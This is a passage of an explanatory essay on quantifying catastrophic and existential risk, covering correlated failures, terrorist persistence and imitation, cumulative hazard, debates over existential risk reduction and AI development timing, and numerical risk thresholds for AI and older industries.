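| 0 | 63.2% | about 1 in 9 million |
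| 0.001 | 50.0% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 21.4% | about 1 in 36 |

Ignoring a correlation of 0.01 would overstate the risk threefold if one failure is enough for catastrophe, but understate it by a factor of more than 200,000 if catastrophe takes ten failures. A correlation this weak would be very hard to detect in accident records, so anyone estimating the risk of a catastrophe that takes many failures needs to search separately for causes the actors share.

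The risk over many years also depends on how long a shared cause lasts. Suppose again that everyone's yearly chance is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, so the chance of surviving the first year is 0.568. If the value never changes, the chance of surviving ten years is about 50 percent, since a world with a value of 0 is permanently safe. If everyone gets a new shared value each year, the chance is 0.568^10, or about 0.35 percent.

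### Repeated attempts by one actor

A group that tries ten times, with an independent 10 percent chance each time, has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But a group may lack something essential without knowing it. If half of all groups lack it and cannot succeed, while the others have a 20 percent chance on each attempt, the chance of success on a first attempt is still 10 percent. The chance of success within ten attempts, however, is only 45 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent, however many attempts a group makes.

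Each failure makes it more likely that the group faces the obstacle. After ten failures that probability is 90 percent, so the chance of success on the eleventh attempt is about 2 percent instead of 10 percent.

Aum Shinrikyo had an obstacle of this kind when it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) identified the bacteria as a strain used to vaccinate animals, and a survey of local doctors found no human cases. Repeating the release with the same strain would have added very little danger. The cult also failed with botulinum toxin, and according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it most likely never had a suitable organism for either weapon. Its many failed releases are therefore much weaker evidence about other groups than the same number of failures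 by unconnected groups would be.

But Aum kept trying, and its 1995 subway attack with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. According to Fox News, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) found that persistence was key to the cult's success with sarin. Bleek warns that failed attacks may come before more successful ones.

Learning can cancel the effect of a hidden obstacle. Suppose a group facing the obstacle in the example has a 10 percent chance of finding and removing it after each failure. The chance of success within ten attempts then returns to 65 percent. If learning also improves a group's methods, the risk can be much higher than the simple formula suggests. A group whose chance of success stays at 1 percent per attempt has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If its chance instead rises by one percentage point each time,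 from 1 percent to 10 percent, it has a 43 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

As terrorist groups gain experience, they attack more often, but their attacks do not become deadlier. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found this pattern in nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008. They attribute the faster pace mainly to growth. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time. The group can therefore attack more often even if each attack takes as long to prepare as before.

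*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) describes a similar acceleration with a "progress curve", a type of formula also used to describe how production speeds up with practice. The nth gap between days with fatal attacks is the first gap multiplied by n^(−b), where b measures the acceleration. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 1, the first ten gaps add up to 293 days instead of 1,000. Only about half of the provinces studied had enough fatal attacks to produce a meaningful curve.

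If Clauset and Gleditsch are right, an estimate for an established group should assume that attempts become more frequent over time while the severity of each stays the same. That fits groups that already have working weapons, but Aum was still trying to make one, and trial and error could change its chance of success.

### Imitation after an attack

Attackers also copy one another. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, extorted $200,000 and escaped by parachute. A series of hijackings for money followed.

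If each attack directly inspires m more on average, one original attack leads to an expected total of 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), as long as m is below 1. The total is two attacks if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit unless m later falls below 1.

Imitators matter when the catastrophe takes many acts or when a smaller attack gives others the idea for a larger one, but they make no difference after an attack that ends civilization.

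In *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, Porter and White (2012) fitted a model of this kind to attacks in Indonesia and Timor-Leste from 1994 to 2000. They estimated that each day with an attack led to an average of 0.89 further attack days, half of them within 16 days. Counting indirect effects, one original attack day would result in about nine attack days, including itself.

In these records, clustering also changed the risk on a given day. If the attacks had been independent and equally frequent, about 238 of the 2,557 days would have had at least one, but only 158 did. Almost no days would have had three or more attacks, but 12 did, including one with 36. Coordinated planning probably explains many of these 12 days better than imitation does.

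Outside events can also produce clusters. A political crisis might provoke several groups at once, even if they ignore one another. Porter and White accept that this may explain part of the pattern. Their model predicted attack days from 2001 to 2007 better than models without imitation, but this doesn't prove imitation, because a recent attack can help predict the next one even when both have the same outside cause.

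The evidence from hijackings is more specific because it separates successes from failures. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes an earlier study by Holden of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Each successful hijacking for transportation led to an average of 0.75 more attempts, and each successful one for extortion led to two. Failed hijackings had no such effect. In their own data on 826 hijackings worldwide, Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after several successes close together.

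If only successes inspire imitators, better defenses reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. Suppose that each success leads to two more attempts and that 30 percent of attempts succeed. One original attempt then leads, on average, to 2.5 attempts, counting the original, of which 0.75 succeed. If defenses cut the success rate to 5 percent, the totals fall to 1.1 attempts and 0.06 successes. Cutting the success rate by a factor of six therefore cuts the number of successes by a factor of more than 13.

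### Defenses after a warning

People also respond to attacks by protecting themselves. Sotos leaves out the effects of near misses, but they could greatly change the result. Suppose the 1,000 actors each make one attempt, one after another, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of failing in a way that alarms the public. The first alarming failure immediately leads to defenses that cut the chance of catastrophe per attempt to a tenth. The total chance of catastrophe then falls from 63 percent to about 17 percent. If alarming failures are as rare as catastrophes, it falls only to about 46 percent, because a catastrophe is as likely as a warning to come first.

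Hijackings show how large the response can be. The United States had 39 in 1969. In January and February 1973 the government put metal detectors in airports, required police at passenger checkpoints and signed an agreement with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers. Only two hijackings of flights from US airports took place that year. Dugan and colleagues' estimates correspond to an 80 percent fall in the rate of new attempts on such flights. They also estimate that the chance of success fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. Because the three measures came within about a month of each other, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

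Landes estimated in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that without mandatory screening, and with the chance of arrest at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. Such comparisons may overstate the effect of the defenses, since governments tend to act when attacks are at their worst and a wave of imitation with m below 1 ends by itself. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from 174 between 1968 and 1972 to 56 in the years that followed, although many other countries adopted metal detectors too.

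The 1973 measures had no statistically significant effect on hijackings by terrorists, but this is weak evidence that terrorists ignored them, because the data included only 123 such hijackings. The estimated effect was a fall of almost half, not significantly different from the effect on other hijackers.

The response to an attack also depends on the society. Hamilton and Hamilton (1983), in *Dynamics of terrorism*, studied data on international terrorism in 16 countries from 1968 to 1978 and found some evidence that attacks were less likely to keep inciting others in poorer, less democratic and less educated countries. They suggest that repression may be easier there. An estimate of m from one country may therefore not hold in another.

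Attackers may also respond to a defense by changing their methods. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, call this "far from inevitable" and note that measures against one type of crime often reduce others. Switching away from a catastrophic weapon can itself lower the risk. Some of the plotters in Binder's data turned to conventional attacks, which could still kill many people but would be very unlikely to end civilization.

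## Turning a yearly chance into a long-run one and a limit for each actor

A yearly chance of catastrophe that looks tolerable may be intolerable over a longer period. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. At a constant rate, the cumulative hazard would be 0.1 after a century and 1 after a thousand years, so the chance of extinction would be 9.5 percent in the first century and 63 percent within a thousand years. An online essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, extends the calculation to give a 99.3 percent chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 that humanity would survive for 10,000 years.

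Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and 1 − e^(−H) approaches 1. A lower constant rate only delays it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the rate of human extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids is below one in 870,000 a year, much lower than 0.1 percent. That would give a median survival time of over 600,000 years.

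### Hazards that fall

Civilization can survive indefinitely only if H stays finite, which means that the hazard rate has to keep falling toward zero. If the rate starts at h₀ and halves every T years, the total over all future time is

**H = h₀ × T / ln 2**

A rate that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 20 years adds up to 0.01 × 20 / 0.693, or about 0.29, over all future years. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is then about 25 percent, and nearly all of that risk falls in the first century.

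| Hazard rate | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 20 years | 24% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The same, but stops falling at 0.01% | 24% | 31% | 72% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, halves after 20 years, then after 40 more, then after 80 more, and so on | 30% | 54% | 71% | 100% |

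The constant rate looks safest for the first century, but after about 290 years the world that started with ten times the hazard is more likely to have survived. The last row shows that a rate can fall forever and still make catastrophe certain. In that row the rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, so H grows without limit. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/t^k, H is finite only when k is greater than 1.

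### Thorstad's objection to cumulative risk

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often measure the value of a precaution by its effect on cumulative risk. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives. He argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives.

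The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this makes an enormous change look tiny. He works through the example in a series of blog posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A billion years contains ten million centuries, and a millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8. For humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving every century, the risk r in each one must satisfy

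**(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8**

This gives an r of about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk think the risk now exceeds 10 percent per century. Starting from 10 percent, humanity would have to cut the risk by a factor of about 54,000 and keep it that low for a billion years. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's statement isn't strictly false, but he calls it badly misleading. He adds that people today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but can hardly expect to control it in the distant future.

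*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. A simple calculation shows why they may not strengthen it. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity survives four full centuries on average. Making the present century perfectly safe raises the average to five. If the risk is 1 percent, doing the same raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because the later risks remain.

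These results change if the risk falls. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that existential risk nearly vanishes after this century, and that otherwise it stays too high for humanity to last a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then raise the chance of lasting a billion years by 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is 10,000 times the reduction in Bostrom's example, and no one has to control the distant future to achieve it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a low probability of reaching a nearly safe state makes reducing the risk extremely valuable.

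The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely such a safe state is. Thorstad's formula is correct for a constant risk, and the strength of Bentham's Bulldog's reply depends on the probability one assigns to the risk falling almost to zero. Anyone who reports a reduction in risk should give the period it covers and say whether it is in percentage points or a share of the original risk.

### State risk and step risk

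Whether the hazard falls may depend on how quickly humanity leaves a dangerous condition. State risk comes from being in such a condition and grows with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and people incur it once. Bostrom popularized the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the main example of a step risk is creating AI that far surpasses human abilities.

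State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Step risk is a reason for care in the transition, which may mean waiting if the extra time makes the step safer. When both are present, the chance of surviving a transition made after T years is

**e^(−hT) × (1 − s)**

where h is the hazard rate before the transition and s is the risk of the step if people take it at time T. The formula assumes that the new condition is safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar assumption about superintelligent AI, reasoning that it would probably either cause a catastrophe or be able to prevent all later ones.

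Suppose that the step has a 10 percent risk today, that each year of preparation cuts this risk by a twentieth, and that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The safest time to take the step is in about 32 years. By then its risk has fallen to about 2 percent, and 32 years of background hazard bring the total to about 5 percent. Waiting a century would be almost as risky as taking the step now. If the background hazard were 1 percent a year, the safest choice would be to take the step at once.

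Waiting another year is worthwhile if it increases the chance of a safe step by a larger percentage than the background hazard for that year. Bostrom attributes this rule to a 2021 model by D. Binder (not the terrorism researcher). In the example, the first year of preparation raises the chance of a safe step from 90 percent to 90.5 percent, a proportional gain of about 0.56 percent. Waiting that year is therefore worthwhile if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, but not if it is 1 percent.

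The two kinds of risk can therefore support opposite policies, depending on which is larger. In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged that the state risk of the world before advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, this was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was mostly undesirable.

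### The death rate of waiting

A newer working paper, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), gives much more weight to the harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure disease and aging. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If everyone instead had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, meaning x is below about 97 percent.

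This death rate has the same mathematical role as a state risk, but ordinary deaths do not end civilization, so the 2.5 percent should not count toward an estimate of the chance of extinction. With the step risk from the earlier example, someone who wants to minimize the chance of extinction should wait about 32 years. Under Bostrom's formula for the life expectancy of existing people, an immediate launch is best, because the 2.5 percent death rate is much more than the 0.56 percent gained from a year of preparation.

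Bostrom states that he considers only the interests of people who already exist. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of him, given his earlier emphasis on the vast number of people who might live in the future. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but set it aside because the text was getting too long.

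Even for existing people, a pause of months or a few years before full deployment is often best in his model when he assumes that safety research advances fastest just after AI developers have a system ready to test. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent.

### Whether faster progress is safer

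Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a case for speed that includes future generations. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and civilization passes through each level once. Suppose that the rate at one stage is 0.2 percent a year. Spending 50 years there adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, but spending 25 years adds only 0.05. If h(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A and v(A) is the speed of progress through that level, then

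**H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA**

Doubling the speed at every level halves H. This holds even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one, because civilization has to pass through it either way. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard rate constant and so makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

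This model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safer. Thorstad points out the same gap in arguments that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". A second model gives a possible reason. A government decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky technology or paying for systems that detect pandemics. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

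In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year and begins to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, humanity would skip a decade of risk and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent isn't a forecast. The small gain is more informative, since it suggests that a modest acceleration would achieve little even in a world that suits their argument.

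The argument can fail in several ways. First, it fails if the value of extra consumption declines too slowly as people become richer. Economists measure how fast it declines with γ, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, as in the last row of the earlier table, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero, and faster growth can shorten the time civilization is likely to last.

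The result also assumes that everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of the paper's counterexamples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. H changes from finite to infinite, so the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. Something similar could happen if research quickly increased the number of people able to make a pathogen, as in Sotos's model with growth, but testing and distributing vaccines still took as long as before.

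Governments might also respond badly. The second model assumes an ideal policy, although the planner in it may care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that some researchers argue real governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They also warn against using their result to oppose regulation, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

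A step risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that its hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time exposed to it, so without any change in policy the cumulative hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, much as the total danger in Russian roulette depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not how fast. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard. Better policy can make acceleration safer here too, but mainly when one precaution covers many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, while protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory.

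In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's work doubted that stagnation would be so dangerous. The commenter expected the hazard rate to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. This is plausible for risks that come from experiments, but less so for nuclear weapons, which already exist, or for biotechnology, where knowledge could keep spreading to more people after research stopped.

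In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine state and step risk and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this as a general case for speed: risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But according to a passage that 2PM itself quotes from the paper, faster growth increases step risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate is then above zero but could still be lower than today's.

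Suppose that at today's speed the state risk is 0.02 percent a year and the step risk is 0.08 percent a year, with ζ equal to 2. The progress that now takes a century adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard. At half the speed it takes two centuries and adds 0.04 from each risk, or 0.08 in all, which is the lowest total possible at any speed. If the two risks were swapped, the safest speed would be twice today's. Whether it is safer to slow down or speed up therefore depends on the relative size of two risks that nobody has measured well.

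### Working back from a tolerable total

The same arithmetic can turn a tolerable total into a limit for each actor. Suppose that society is willing to accept a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe over a century, which allows about 0.01 percent a year. If B is the tolerated yearly total and n independent actors share it equally, the limit for each is

**p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n) ≈ B / n**

For a total yearly chance of 0.01 percent, each of ten actors may have a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year, and each of a thousand actors may have a chance of 1 in 10 million.

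| Actors | Yearly limit for each, to keep the total at 0.01% | Yearly total if each has a chance of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% |

The last column assumes that a regulator sets a limit for ten actors and never revises it. The total could then grow a thousandfold even if every actor obeyed the limit.

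Shared flaws need their own allowance within the total limit. If the total yearly chance of catastrophe is limited to 0.01 percent and a flaw common to ten actors carries a 0.005 percent chance, that flaw uses up half the limit, and each actor's separate yearly risk has to stay below 1 in 200,000. If the shared flaw carries a 0.02 percent chance, the total exceeds the limit no matter how low the actors' separate risks are.

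The shares do not have to be equal. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for a single AI system, divided among its datasets, hardware and models. The system can stay within its budget even if one component exceeds its share, as long as another leaves enough of its share unused. *CENTRY* applies the idea only within one system. Developers could divide a budget in the same way, and a regulator could give a larger share to a company whose work has greater benefits, but someone would have to add up all the shares.

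### Limits for reactors, aircraft and launches

Older industries already have numerical limits on risk. The examples below come from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and from an online compilation, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*.

| Event | Limit or target | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | flight-hour |
| Damage to a reactor core, United States | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year |
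| Large release of radioactive material, United States | 1 in 100,000 | reactor-year |
| Damage to a reactor core, France and Russia | 1 in 100,000 | reactor-year |
| Large release of radioactive material, France and Russia | 1 in 10 million | reactor-year |
| Death from a nuclear plant, United Kingdom | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | plant-year |
| Harm to the public from a space launch, United States | 1 in 10,000 | launch |

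All of these limits apply to a unit of activity, so the total risk they allow grows with the amount of activity. If 400 reactors each had exactly the American limit for core damage, the chance that at least one would suffer it would be about 4 percent each year and 63 percent over 25 years. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, a failure at the aviation limit would occur about once in ten years. If 100 different types of failure were each at that limit, there would be about ten failures a year in total. Real reactors and aircraft may be much safer than the limits require.

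Limits of this kind make sense when one accident does limited damage. If air traffic doubles, there may be twice as many crashes, but twice as many people travel and each passenger faces the same danger. For a catastrophe that ends civilization, the total risk matters more than the risk per unit, because the catastrophe also kills people who gained nothing from the activity, and nobody can learn from it and improve the rules.

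Even a total of 0.01 percent a year is generous by these standards. For an event that would kill all 8.2 billion people, it amounts to an average of 820,000 deaths a year. It is also about three times the loosest American target for structural failure in an ordinary home or office building. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives that target as about 1 in 33,000 a year, and argues that the tolerated risk from superintelligence should be considerably lower than the risk accepted for the collapse of a skyscraper.

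### AI thresholds and the number of developers

Government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. AI companies have mostly set their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do. A company might promise extra safeguards once its model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, without saying what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

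*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes something closer to the nuclear and aviation limits. It defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, and recommends stating it as a probability multiplied by a severity. But under the framework, each developer sets its own tolerance, after consulting the public and regulators where possible. One example is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If ten developers each applied this limit to their own models, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one developer's models enabled such damage could reach 65 percent a year. To keep that chance at 10 percent, each developer's limit would have to be about 1 percent.

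According to the same paper, no AI developer explicitly stated its risk tolerance this way in early 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later gave one company a zero on this point because, although its framework included numerical risk scores, the company had never said which score would be too high. Unless each company states a limit, nobody can check whether the limits add up to an acceptable total.

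The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Each model above that threshold is subject to extra duties, but the Act sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and the threshold does not become stricter as more developers cross it.

Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use different baselines and that these can shift, so the total risk from all models may rise without anyone noticing. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.10 percent and a new model raises it to 0.11 percent. The next developer includes that model in its baseline and adds another 0.01 percentage points. After 50 such releases the yearly chance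 is 0.60 percent, although every developer has correctly reported a marginal risk of 0.01 percentage points.

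## Checking an estimate against the record and against forecasts

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Any estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war has to be consistent with those 81 years, but a record that short is consistent with a very wide range of risks, including some that would make nuclear war almost certain within a century.

### What 81 clean years can rule out

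If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

**p ≈ 3 / n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the upper limit is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years would be about 98 percent.

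| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of at least one war in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The record is strong evidence against 10 percent a year and fairly strong evidence against 3.7 percent. It barely helps distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent, because a clean record is nearly equally likely at both rates. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.01 percent a year would take 30,000 clean years.

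The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule that gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years with s events, the chance of an event in the next year is

**(s + 1) / (n + 2)**

For 81 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a chance of war next year of 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. On the same assumption, the chance of m more years without war after n such years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For another century that is 82/182, or 45 percent, which leaves a 55 percent chance of war. Compounding a fixed 1.2 percent for a hundred years would give 70 percent. Laplace's figure is lower because it treats the annual probability as unknown but the same in every year, and this uncertainty raises the chance of a century without war.

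Laplace's starting point is hard to defend here because it gives even odds that the yearly chance of nuclear war is above 50 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and cuts the estimate for next year to 0.6 percent. When the record contains no events, the choice of starting point can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

### A record from few actors

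Both rules assume that the future resembles the past, which is a poor assumption if the number of actors is growing. Suppose that ten actors were able to cause a catastrophe throughout the 81 years and none did. The record then covers 810 actor-years without a catastrophe, so the upper limit for each actor is 3/810, or 0.37 percent a year. If 1,000 actors each had that rate, the cumulative hazard over a single year would be 3.7, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 98 percent.

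The earlier limit for each of the 1,000 actors was a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe a year. Showing that each actor stays below that limit would take 30 million actor-years of records with no catastrophes. Ten actors would need three million years to accumulate that many.

New actors may also differ from the old ones. The nuclear record comes from a handful of governments, which have armies, borders and successors to think about, so it is weak evidence about individuals. There may be no record at all for engineered pathogens that could end civilization. If nobody has yet had the ability to use one, the lack of a catastrophe is no evidence of restraint.

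### Whether survivors can learn from their survival

Unlike a nuclear war that left survivors, an event that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it. Some philosophers and physicists conclude that survival is a misleading guide to the risk of extinction, an effect known as observation selection. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies this to cosmic disasters. Even if such disasters sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had escaped.

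They get around the problem by using evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. The other planets of the solar system have not collapsed into black holes in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than twice as old. These observations put an upper limit on the rate of most of the disasters they consider. The method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, because no one could see it before it destroyed them.

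For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation. Suppose that disasters strike any region at a constant rate of 1/τ, so that a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). The planets on which observers live then have formation dates distributed as

**(rate of planet formation at time t) × e^(−t/τ)**

If disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to rule out an average time between disasters below 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

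The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the formation date is not evidence about most of these dangers. Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the error is in the factor e^(−t/τ), which measures time from the Big Bang instead of from the planet's formation, even though an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If the danger begins only when the planet forms, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, whatever the rate of disasters.

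Kent is right about asteroids, black holes and most of the other examples. Vacuum decay is different because it would also stop new planets from forming in the region, so the factor belongs in that case. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier draft and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

Kent also disputed their limit of one in a trillion a year for the risk that a particle accelerator destroys Earth. They had divided the natural rate by 1,000, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often than accelerators do. Kent pointed out that the right divisor was only 10 under the most cautious assumptions in the underlying safety report.

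Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the worry that survivors will underestimate the risk of catastrophe. A 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of histories that nobody could survive to observe. In the 2010 paper's model, each generation faces a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, a generation has a 5 percent chance of an eruption that life survives and a 50 percent chance of no eruption. Among generations that survive, only one in 11 had an eruption. The true rate is 5.5 times as high, which suggests that survivors will badly underestimate it.

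Thomas, a philosopher, replies that this calculation starts from a known P and asks what survivors will see, whereas survivors know what they have seen and want to find P. The chance of a particular history with k eruptions in n generations, all of them survived, is

**P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k**

Only the last factor reflects the survivors' luck, and it does not contain P, so it does not make any value of P more likely than another. The rest of the formula is the same as for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, so survivors should estimate P from the observed frequency, as they would for the coin. Given that life survived, the frequency of eruptions is probably lower than P, but long survival is also evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel.

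Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whose existence does not depend on Earth's volcanoes. She can clearly treat Earth's quiet history as evidence of a low eruption rate. An observer on Earth has the same facts about the volcanoes, and Thomas sees no reason why knowing "I am on Earth" should change the estimate.

One step remains contested because some theories of probability hold that people should adjust their estimates when an event affects how many people ever exist. Thomas expects readers to disagree about whether to do so here, but he identifies a clear mistake in treating survival as uninformative. If Thomas is right, the simple methods work even for extinction. Applying the rule of three to the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 a year for extinction from natural causes.

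That limit does not apply to dangers that humans have created. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes from their result for the same reason. Under Thomas's argument, the years since 1945 count as evidence about nuclear extinction, but there are only 81 of them.

### Large attacks from the record of small ones

When a disaster has happened once or never, smaller events of the same kind can provide more data. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a freak event. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. The database records 2,749 deaths in the attack on New York, nearly six times as many as in the next deadliest attack.

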